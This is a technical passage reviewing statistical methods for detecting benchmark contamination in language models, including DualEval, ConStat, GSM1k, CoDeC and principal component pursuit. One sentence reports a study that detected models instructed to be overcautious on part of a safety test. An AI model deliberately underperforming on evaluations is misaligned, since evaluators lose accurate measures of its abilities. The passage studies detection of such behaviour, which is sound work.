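With a model fitted to the original data, *DualEval* reached an AUROC above 0.995 and an AUPRC between 0.80 and 0.99. It also raised low scores by two standard deviations on open-ended prompts, where a second AI model scores the quality of each answer. AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.98 on these prompts, but AUPRC fell as low as 0.28 in some settings.

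When the researchers refitted the model to the altered data, detection got worse but stayed better than chance, because the fit absorbed some of the flips. Each item has only 18 results, so a single flip can change its estimated difficulty considerably. Suppose no model solves an item, and the clean fit gives each model a 1% chance of solving it. A flipped answer would have a standardised residual of 9.9. If the new fit spread that one success evenly over the 18 results, each model's chance would rise to 5.6% and the residual would fall to 4.1. Several flips for the same weak model would also raise its estimated ability.

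An analyst would not usually have the data behind the clean fit, which used the unaltered answers of the same 18 models, including the true result for every entry that the researchers later flipped. They consider this realistic when a benchmark has trustworthy past results for screening new submissions. Past results can fix item difficulty, but a new model's ability still has to be estimated from its own answers, which may be contaminated.

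The placement of the flips also made them easy to find. The researchers chose which wrong answers to flip from those with the lowest product of the model's accuracy and the share of models that solved the item. These are mostly weak models' failures on hard items, where a correct answer is most surprising. The product is zero for any item that no model solved, so many of the flips may have created an item's only correct answer.

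Real memorisation would also affect easier items. Suppose the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst knows them exactly. If wrong answers were flipped at random, AUROC would be just over 0.91, and AUPRC would be 0.42 with 5% of entries flipped and 0.11 with 0.5%. The near-perfect figures therefore depend considerably on which entries the researchers chose to flip.

### Three unverified anomalies

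*DualEval* also lists three surprising right answers in the unaltered data, all with standardised residuals above 3.5. GPT-4.1, which ranked 16th of 18 in mathematics, picked the next number in the sequence 2, 11, 23, 51, 119. Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked last in the other two groups, answered a medical question about genetic disorders and solved a programming task from MBPP-Plus, a version of MBPP with more thorough tests. The fitted chances of success were 4%, 3% and 7%, in that order. The researchers consider earlier exposure to these items plausible, but they call the cases candidates and have not verified any.

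A lucky guess is another plausible explanation. The sequence question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, but the logistic model makes no allowance for guessing. With a 25% chance of success, the residual would be 1.7 instead of 4.8. The medical question is also multiple-choice.

The programming task is to compute "the sum of the per-digit difference between two integers", which is ambiguous. For 21 and 19, summing the differences between matching digits gives 9, while summing the digits of the difference gives 2. If the tests require the reading that most strong models did not choose, a weak model could pass by choosing it, and a model that had memorised the solution would also pass.

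Luck alone could also explain these large residuals. If a tenth of the 14,400 right-or-wrong results had a 4% chance of being right, about 58 would be right by luck. The fitted chances are also imprecise, differing from the observed success rates by an average of 4 to 7 percentage points on results held out from the fit. If the true chance is 10% but the fitted one is 4%, a correct answer gets a residual of 4.9 when it should get 3.0.

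### An inflated benchmark

Smola altered benchmark scores instead of single answers, to test whether contamination distorts the choice of benchmarks when an evaluator can run only a few and must predict the rest. In each of three score matrices, Smola raised one benchmark's scores by 0.1 or 0.2 of the score range for a random 10% or 30% of models, then reran the selection rules, using 20 random draws per setting.

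The facility location rule favours benchmarks that correlate highly with many others. In the strongest setting, it never placed the inflated benchmark among its first five choices. On MMLU, the inflated subject was "miscellaneous", and its median position under this rule fell from 3rd to 14th of 57. An entropy-based rule, which favours benchmarks that the earlier choices predict poorly, moved the same subject from 57th to a median of 10th. On a matrix of text-embedding tests, the entropy rule put the inflated benchmark among its first five choices in 90% of draws.

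Both results make sense because inflating some scores at random weakens a benchmark's correlations with the others. Adding 20 points to the scores of 30% of models introduces variation with a standard deviation of 9.2 points that can't be predicted from the other columns. If the clean scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.95 with another subject would fall to about 0.81.

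The experiment shows that some selection rules avoid an inflated benchmark, but it does not test whether the models with inflated scores can be identified. A low rank under facility location would also be weak evidence that a benchmark is contaminated, since a chess test unlike anything else in the suite would rank low too. Smola acknowledges that the simulation adds a fixed amount to scores and does not model which questions leaked to which models.

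The same altered tables could test PCP. On MMLU, 30% of the 5,452 models is 1,636, while under the earlier formula for equally able models, about 3,090 could share a gain before PCP fails. This would be a fairly easy case for PCP if the scores had no noise.

### Leaked exam questions

In exams, the contamination is real, although investigators can't be certain who cheated. Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, look for cheats and leaked items at the same time. They write the log-odds that person i answers item j correctly as

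θᵢ − βⱼ + ξᵢηⱼδ

where θᵢ is the person's ability and βⱼ the item's difficulty. The indicator ξᵢ is 1 for a cheat and ηⱼ is 1 for a leaked item, and both are otherwise 0. The advantage δ therefore applies only when a cheat answers a leaked item. A second equation does the same for response times, because people who have seen a question tend to answer it faster. The method estimates the probability that each indicator is 1, without knowing any cheats or leaked items in advance.

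The term ξᵢηⱼδ adds the same shift to every score in a block of the table. Principal component pursuit (PCP) can place such a block in the low-rank part, as if it reflected an extra ability. The exam model avoids this by allowing only one ability and treating any block of unexpectedly good answers as cheating.

Chen and colleagues applied it to a professional licensing exam with 1,624 test takers and 170 items. The testing organisation had flagged 41 people as likely cheats and 64 items as leaked, using data analysis and other evidence from an investigation. The researchers used these labels only to check their results.

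| Basis of the ranking | AUROC for people | AUROC for items |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 0.552 | 0.524 |
| Average response time (log scale) | 0.717 | 0.606 |
| Model of the answers | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Model of answers and response times | 0.892 | 0.867 |

The share of right answers is a weak sign of cheating because cheating gives only a modest advantage. The estimated advantage, δ = 0.895, would raise a 50% chance of success to 71%. With the fitted difficulties, a cheat gains about nine right answers on the 64 leaked items, while total scores have a standard deviation of about 17. The model does better because it uses the fact that the same people do unexpectedly well on the same items.

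An AUROC of 0.868 still means that a flagged person ranks on average below about 209 of the 1,583 others. Most of the flagged people had an estimated probability of cheating close to 1, but a few had very low ones, which lowered the group's average rank. The organisation may also have missed some cheats, who would then count as false alarms.

The model also provides an estimate of its false accusation rate. With that rate limited to 5%, it flagged 46 people. In data simulated from the same model, the median false accusation rate was 4.8% under the same limit, and the median AUROC was 0.98. Those simulations had a larger advantage from cheating and four times the share of cheats. In a real exam, the accuracy of the estimated rate depends on how well the model fits, and Chen and colleagues recommend further investigation of anyone it flags.

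This analysis would be harder for language models because there are so few of them. In the exam, 41 cheats produce about 5.5 extra right answers on each leaked item, or 1.9 standard deviations. Four contaminated models with the same advantage would produce about half an extra right answer, or 0.6 standard deviations. Memorised answers may give language models a much larger advantage, which would make contamination easier to detect. The assumption that each cheat knows all the leaked items is also doubtful for models trained on different datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest allowing several groups of cheats and items, but each group would then contain even fewer models.

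The exam model allows only one ability, so it would also misclassify a coding strength shared by several language models as leaked answers. The researchers suggest checking the single-ability assumption on older exam data without leaks.

### Unusual patterns across a whole row

Person-fit statistics measure how improbable one test taker's whole set of answers is, given their estimated ability. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, examines one of the most popular, l_z. If xᵢ is 1 for a right answer to item i and 0 for a wrong one, pᵢ is the expected chance of success, and wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), then

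l_z = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The weight wᵢ is negative for items that the test taker should usually get wrong, so successes on these hard items lower l_z. Failures on easy items also lower it.

Suppose a language model has a 90% chance on each of 250 easy items and a 10% chance on each of 250 hard ones. If it memorises a tenth of each group, it gains 2.5 right answers on easy items and 22.5 on hard ones. Its score rises by 5 percentage points, and l_z falls to about −3.0. That calculation uses the model's true ability, but an analyst has to estimate ability from answers that include the memorised ones. The estimate is then too high, so the successes on hard items look less surprising and l_z falls only to about −2.3.

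Using an estimated ability also reduces the ordinary variation of l_z. Sinharay explains that comparing l_z with a standard normal distribution therefore flags too few people. A corrected version, l_z*, divides by this smaller standard deviation. In the example, the correction hardly changes the result because the easy and hard items nearly balance. The correction can't recover a gain that the ability estimate has fully absorbed. If all 500 items were equally difficult, the same 5-point gain would be indistinguishable from higher ability.

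In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether person-fit statistics could detect when a language model had been instructed to be overcautious on part of a safety test. The statistics caught at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models as well. So the approach can work on language models, but memorised answers may produce a weaker pattern.

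Mateos and Giannakis used a form of robust PCA that flags whole rows, like the row version of outlier pursuit. In a simulated survey of 1,000 people and 200 agree-or-disagree questions, they replaced the answers of 20 people with random ones. The 20 largest outliers were exactly those people, with a clear gap in size between the 20th and 21st.

They also analysed real answers from 437 people to a 44-item personality questionnaire and identified eight people as outliers. Nobody knew which answers were careless, so they counted how often each person gave contradictory ratings to items that should agree. All eight outliers were among the twenty most inconsistent people, and they included the top two. This is reasonable support for the method, but careless answering disrupts a person's whole row of the matrix. A language model that memorised one benchmark would have a much less unusual row.

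The method also missed bad data from a person who had given every item the neutral rating of 3, because the low-rank part reproduced those answers well. When the researchers inserted ten rows of random answers and ten rows of constant 3s, only the random rows stood out. The method would also miss contamination proportional to the loadings, for the same reason.

### A fair test of PCP

A test of PCP needs simple baselines because large spikes are easy to find. In the earlier 4 × 4 example, one such baseline predicts each score by adding the model's average to the benchmark's average and subtracting the overall average. The largest residual, 11.6, is at Model B's memorised entry, and the next largest is 6.3. This baseline therefore identifies the right entry without a low-rank decomposition, although it underestimates the gain.

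A direct test could start with 84 open-weight models and 133 benchmarks. Researchers would give two versions of each model the same extra training, but add copies of half of a benchmark's items to the training data for one version. The score matrix would use scores on the copied half. Scores on the other half would show how much of the gain extends to unseen items, so that a broad improvement like the one on MuSR does not count as memorisation. The matrix should include only one version of each model at a time, because including the clean version would make the contaminated one far too easy to detect.

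To isolate the effect of clustering, each arrangement could have the same number of contaminated entries.

| Arrangement | Contaminated models | Contaminated benchmarks | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random | Random | 144 |
| Widely shared leak | 48 | The same 3 | 144 |
| Shared block | 12 | The same 12 | 144 |
| Extensive contamination | 2 | The same 72 | 144 |

Repeating all four with memorisation effects of about 5, 10 and 20 points would take roughly 480 training runs, including the clean versions, which is about a third of the number of models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned (1,464). Researchers could control the effect by varying the number of copies, but they would need to measure it against each model's clean version because models differ in how readily they memorise.

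The next test should compare PCP with a logistic fit and the row-and-column offsets on the same scores, with the same entries missing. The logistic fit would use item-level results and add up the residuals for each benchmark. No method should have access to a fit on clean data. A fair comparison would also include models trained on similar tasks but not on the test items, and models with a real narrow skill. If a method flags these models as often as it flags contaminated ones, it can't distinguish memorisation from other causes of unusual scores.

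AUPRC would measure how well each method finds the contaminated entries. The clean twins would also show how accurately it estimates the size of each gain, and whether L recovers the score the model would have had without memorisation. A method could find the contaminated entries and still fail at the other two tasks.

All three clustered arrangements have 144 entries, just above the earlier limit of 133, so PCP should tend to count their gains as capability. PCP is most likely to detect scattered gains of 20 points, since smaller ones are hard to tell apart from ordinary prediction errors. If the row-and-column offsets find those gains equally well, PCP has no advantage as a detector.

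## Fresh and reworded questions as a reference

In the earlier 4 × 4 example, contamination could raise Model B's scores to match Model C's, at 50, 40, 30 and 25, without leaving any residual. One score known to be clean would reveal the contamination. Suppose Model B scores 32 on new questions exactly as hard as those in Benchmark 2, which has a loading of 0.8. Its ability is then 32/0.8 = 40, so its scores without contamination would be 40, 32, 24 and 20, and memorisation added 10, 8, 6 and 5 points.

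### Calibrating on clean benchmarks

The same reasoning extends to many models and several factors. Write the score of model i on benchmark j as

Mᵢⱼ = bⱼ + uᵢ · vⱼ + sᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where bⱼ is the benchmark's average, uᵢ the model's abilities, vⱼ the benchmark's loadings, sᵢⱼ the memorisation effect and εᵢⱼ the noise. An analyst who trusts some benchmarks and suspects benchmark j can proceed in four steps:

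1. Fit the factors to the clean benchmarks only, which gives estimated abilities ûᵢ for every model.
2. Take reference models that have not memorised benchmark j, and regress their scores on their estimated abilities to get b̂ⱼ and v̂ⱼ.
3. Subtract the predicted score from the suspect model's actual one: ŝᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ − b̂ⱼ − ûᵢ · v̂ⱼ.
4. Divide ŝᵢⱼ by its standard error, which has to cover both the sampling error in the score and the uncertainty of the prediction. A ratio above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

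A memorised score on benchmark j can't raise the ability estimate here, because that estimate comes from other benchmarks. The procedure also doesn't need the true values of the suspect scores, unlike the clean fit in *DualEval*.

The second step is the weak point, since it requires models that are clean on the suspect benchmark. A matched set of new items removes that requirement. If benchmark j′ has the same average and loadings as j, and no model has seen it, then

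Mᵢⱼ − Mᵢⱼ′ = sᵢⱼ + noise

The model's abilities cancel, however many factors there are.

Both designs assume that the clean and suspect items measure the same abilities. If only the suspect benchmark tests chess, a model that is good at chess will have a positive ŝᵢⱼ without having memorised anything. A difference in format can have the same effect, unless every model gets the same fine-tuning first.

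The new items also have to be as difficult as the originals, or the analyst has to correct for the mismatch. Subtracting the same amount from every model's score isn't enough. If the new items are harder by 0.5 on the logit scale, a model that would score 50% on the originals drops to 38%, while one that would score 90% drops to 85%.

Even with perfect matching, detecting a small effect requires many items. For a model with 70% accuracy, the difference between two independent 500-item tests has a standard error of 2.9 points. To detect a 3-point effect four times out of five at the 5% level, each test would need about 2,900 items. Reworded items allow a more precise comparison than new ones, because a model tends to get an item and its rewording both right or both wrong. With a correlation of 0.7 between those results, the standard error at 500 items would fall to 1.6 points.

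### ConStat step by step

ConStat (Dekoninck et al., 2024) is the closest published method to this design. It uses a single reference benchmark instead of the clean benchmarks, and a curve instead of the factor model.

1. **Reference models.** The researchers chose 20 models from well-known developers and added an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. **Reference benchmark.** They had GPT-4 Turbo reword the items of GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and write about 1,000 new items in the style of each. For all but MMLU, they also used an existing benchmark for a similar task.
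3. **Fitted relation.** They sort the reference models' scores on each benchmark separately and pair them by rank. If three models score 40, 50 and 60 on the reference benchmark and 33, 30 and 45 on the original, the pairs are (40, 30), (50, 33) and (60, 45). A smooth curve H through these pairs converts a reference score into an expected original score.
4. **Excess.** The estimate is δ̂ = (original score) − H(reference score). In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the original. Its actual score is 72%, so δ̂ is 35 points.
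5. **Significance.** They redraw the reference models and the items at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recompute δ̂ each time. If q is the 95th percentile of the recomputed values, 2δ̂ − q is a lower confidence bound for the excess. The excess is significant at the 5% level if this bound is above zero.

To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on half of a benchmark's items, in original or reworded form. The difference in scores between the two halves gave the true effect of contamination. With new items as the reference, ConStat flagged 60 of 61 contaminated models, and its estimates agreed closely with the true effects (r² = 0.94). With reworded items, it flagged 41 of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. The best rival method found 71% and 85% of these models, even with thresholds tuned on items known to be clean. Because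 all 61 models were contaminated, the experiment could not measure false alarms.

ConStat found that some public models of the time had an excess over new items: 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, 6.6 for Llama 3 70B on ARC, and about 6 for Yi 34B on both ARC and HellaSwag. No reference model had a significant excess over reworded items.

The largest excess was Phi-2's score on GSM8K, which was 36 points higher than its MathQA result predicted, but contamination was probably not the cause. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the difference in formats, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning while MathQA requires an immediate choice between options. The excess was highly statistically significant, but the two benchmarks did not measure the same ability.

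The excess is also relative to the reference models. If memorisation had raised all their scores by 5 points, the curve would be 5 points too high, and a model that gained 8 points from memorisation would have an excess of only 3.

### GSM1k, a matched set of new problems

A few weeks before ConStat, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared GSM8K with 1,205 new problems called GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from a language model, following the distribution of solution lengths in GSM8K. The researchers discarded any problem for which a second person got a different answer, then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

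Several checks tested whether the new problems matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. The difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of about 0.4, so this check cannot rule out a small gap in difficulty.

The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families had a gap at almost every size. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points, so a gap of 8 points is well beyond chance, but a gap of 3 points would not be significant. ConStat's finding for Mistral 7B agrees with this, although ConStat used new problems from GPT-4 Turbo.

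Frontier models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that these models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen GSM8K. Memorisation also can't raise a strong model's score much when it is already near the maximum, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that the training data was clean.

### Contamination by presence and by performance

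ConStat defines contamination as any gain that does not generalise, while searches of training data count any leaked item as contamination. The two definitions disagree on some models in the GSM1k study. The developers of the Llemma mathematics models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but the models had almost no gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, yet it gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability, which suggests that the problems were not in its training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that information about correct solutions leaked through the rewards used to train it. Across all models, the rank correlation between the gap and the probability a model gave to the GSM8K test set was only 0.36.

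Selection can also inflate a score. ConStat found excesses of about 9 points on GSM8K for the top three 7B models on a public leaderboard with thousands of entries. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that developers may have chosen these models, or their settings, because they scored well on benchmarks. If no test item was in the training data, such an excess still meets the performance definition but is not a memorisation effect.

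A correlation between contamination and high scores does not establish that memorisation raised the scores. On a tax-law benchmark, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) reports contamination of about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 94.9%, and about 30% for GPT-4.1, which scored 85.7%. Newer models are usually stronger and train on newer text, so this pattern could appear even if memorisation had no effect. The same study found only a weak correlation between contamination and scores when models translated the cases into program code instead of answering directly. Memorised answers could explain this difference, but so could the different skills that the two formats require.

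### How new questions can mislead

If new questions are harder than the old ones, a clean model appears contaminated. If they leak, a contaminated model appears clean.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues show in *Test of Time* (2026) that the drop in accuracy on questions written after a model's training cutoff, which many analysts have taken as a sign of contamination, depends heavily on how the questions are constructed. Questions written by a language model gave a very different pattern over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the same material. This matters for ConStat, whose new items came from a language model. ConStat's curve can correct for a difference in difficulty that affects all models alike, but not for one that affects only newer models.

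New questions may also test old facts. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), who developed AntiLeakBench, warn that newly collected data can contain knowledge that models already had. This is less of a problem for measuring memorised test items, since knowledge from ordinary text is part of capability and should help on both old and new questions. It becomes a problem when a new question closely resembles an older one that was online.

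Keeping a test private delays leaks but makes results harder to check. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes a leaderboard and a few sample questions but not the test itself, and acknowledges that this makes its results harder to reproduce. Even a private test is not fully secret, because testing a company's model usually means sending the company the questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues thought that providers typically don't train on such data, but they held back a few extra problems in case GSM1k leaked. They also promised to publish all of GSM1k by June 2025, so it is not a safe reference for models trained since then.

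### What rewording leaves in place

Rewording keeps the difficulty roughly constant, but a model may still recognise the problem. In the ConStat experiments on GSM8K, the estimated gain on the original items was on average 2.28 times as large when measured against new items as against reworded ones, so about half of the gain carried over to the reworded items. The rewording test missed every model that had trained on reworded problems or had trained on the problems for only one pass. Dekoninck and colleagues consider these cases more likely in practice than repeated training on exact copies.

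Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, ran a similar test with three base models. They fine-tuned each model on GSM8K's training problems to get a clean twin. They then trained one version of the twin further on 660 test problems in their original wording, and another on the same problems reworded, with the numbers, worked solutions and answers unchanged. They evaluated both versions on the original test. The average per-question gap from the clean twin was 70% to 89% as large after training on the reworded problems as after training on the originals. Part of each gap is sampling noise, so the true share is probably somewhat lower, but most of the effect did not depend on the wording.

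More thorough rewording can also make questions harder. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and on versions that referred to the subject only indirectly. Accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper estimates that contamination raised accuracy by only 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the category, so the indirect wording probably made many questions harder. Measuring how much harder would have required models that had not seen the original questions.

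Rewriting questions occasionally seems to raise scores. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model pass each question to a second copy, which answered it. In the noisy condition, one or more copies deleted parts of the question, rewrote it and added irrelevant text. Several models sometimes scored higher in that condition than with a single complete version. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that scattered clues reactivate memorised answers, but several versions can also complement each other, and a copy that rewrites a question may pass on some of its own reasoning. The test had only 100 questions, so this is weak evidence of memorisation.

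Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Emperor’s New Clothes in Benchmarking?* that researchers had proposed many ways to modify or regenerate questions but had still not rigorously tested whether these methods worked.

### Errors that cancel in an average

The main subject of Hou and colleagues is a different problem, which affects any attempt to correct a contaminated score. Researchers usually judge a correction by comparing the corrected average with the clean twin's average. Let Δ(q) be the model's chance of solving question q after correction, minus the clean twin's chance. For N questions, the usual measure and the per-question alternative are

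average gap = |Σ Δ(q)| / N

per-question gap = Σ |Δ(q)| / N

If the correction leaves scores on half of the questions 20 points too high and makes scores on the other half 20 points too low, the average gap is zero, but the per-question gap is 20 points.

Opposite errors mostly cancelled in the average for LNE-blocking, a method that tries to suppress memorised answers by changing how a model generates its output. On Llama 2, questions that were still too easy added 10.4 points to the average, and questions that had become too hard subtracted 8.4. The average gap was therefore only 2.1 points, while the per-question gap was 18.8. The researchers' own method, RailCap, had a larger average gap of 7.9 points but a smaller per-question gap of 16.3.

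Cancellation matters much less for detecting memorisation. Before any correction, upward errors in the same contaminated model's scores came to 35.2 points and downward errors to only 2.8, so comparing averages would have found nearly the whole effect. Cancellation matters more for the low-rank part L because L is itself a corrected table. An item-level L could have the right average for every model and still be wrong about most items.

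The per-question measure also has two weaknesses. Sampling noise always makes it larger, because absolute values can't cancel. Two batches of answers from the same clean model differed by 19 points per question with one answer to each question, and still by 4.1 points with 50 answers to each. The measure also gives a gap of only 21.9 points to a correction that makes the model fail every question, because the clean twin already failed most of them. Hou and colleagues therefore group the questions by the clean twin's chance of success and give each group equal weight, which raises the gap for total failure to 49 points.

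### Marking suspect scores in advance

Evidence from inside a model can indicate which scores to distrust before anyone splits the matrix. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, developed a test called CoDeC for this purpose. For each item x in a dataset, they measure the average log-probability that the model gives to the item's text, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset:

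Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it

The example usually helps with an unfamiliar dataset because it shows the style and format. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds no new information and may disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, though some reached 60%.

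CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%, but it can't identify which items a model has seen. Fine-tuning on some MMLU questions raised the CoDeC score on other MMLU questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) applied CoDeC to text that four Pythia models had trained on and to held-out text from the same sources. CoDeC flagged all 32 combinations of model and text as training data, and was right about half of them. Training only on a benchmark's official training questions is task preparation, but it would probably also give a model a high CoDeC score.

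There is one CoDeC score for each pair of model and benchmark, so the scores form a table of the same shape as the score matrix. An analyst could use them to give each entry its own penalty in principal component pursuit:

minimise ‖L‖∗ + Σ λᵢⱼ|Sᵢⱼ| subject to L + S = M

A penalty of zero has the same effect as hiding the score and predicting it from the rest. A very large penalty keeps S at zero, which suits scores on new, private tests. Intermediate values can help with shared contamination. In an 84 × 133 matrix, PCP tends to count a block of equal gains as capability if it has more than 133 entries, and halving the penalty on the block raises that threshold to 532. A lower penalty also makes it easier for a real strength to end up in S if the flag is wrong, so flagged scores still need a comparison with clean items.

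*Excess Separability* (2026) derives a familiarity score for each item from a model's internal activations, but describes the score as too noisy to judge individual items. It proposes comparing accuracy on the most and least familiar quarters of a benchmark. Easy items probably recur more often online, so an analyst first needs to match the two quarters for difficulty, which can be estimated from models that predate the benchmark.

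Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many items such a comparison needs. If a share α of the items leaked, and leaked items score e standard deviations higher than clean ones on average, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level takes roughly

m = (2.49 / (αe))²

items. They trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension questions and measured how much more familiar those questions became than unseen ones. The last column below applies the formula to a benchmark with 10% leaked items.

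| What the model saw | Gain in familiarity (standard deviations) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | about 600 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | about 1,300 |
| Shuffled word order | 0.44 | about 3,200 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | no detectable signal |

When the formula called for only a few dozen items, the number actually needed was up to about twice as large. The formula also needs an estimate of e, which requires matched clean items that outsiders rarely have for a closed model. Many benchmarks have fewer than 1,300 items, so an audit that finds nothing may have been too small to detect paraphrased leaks.
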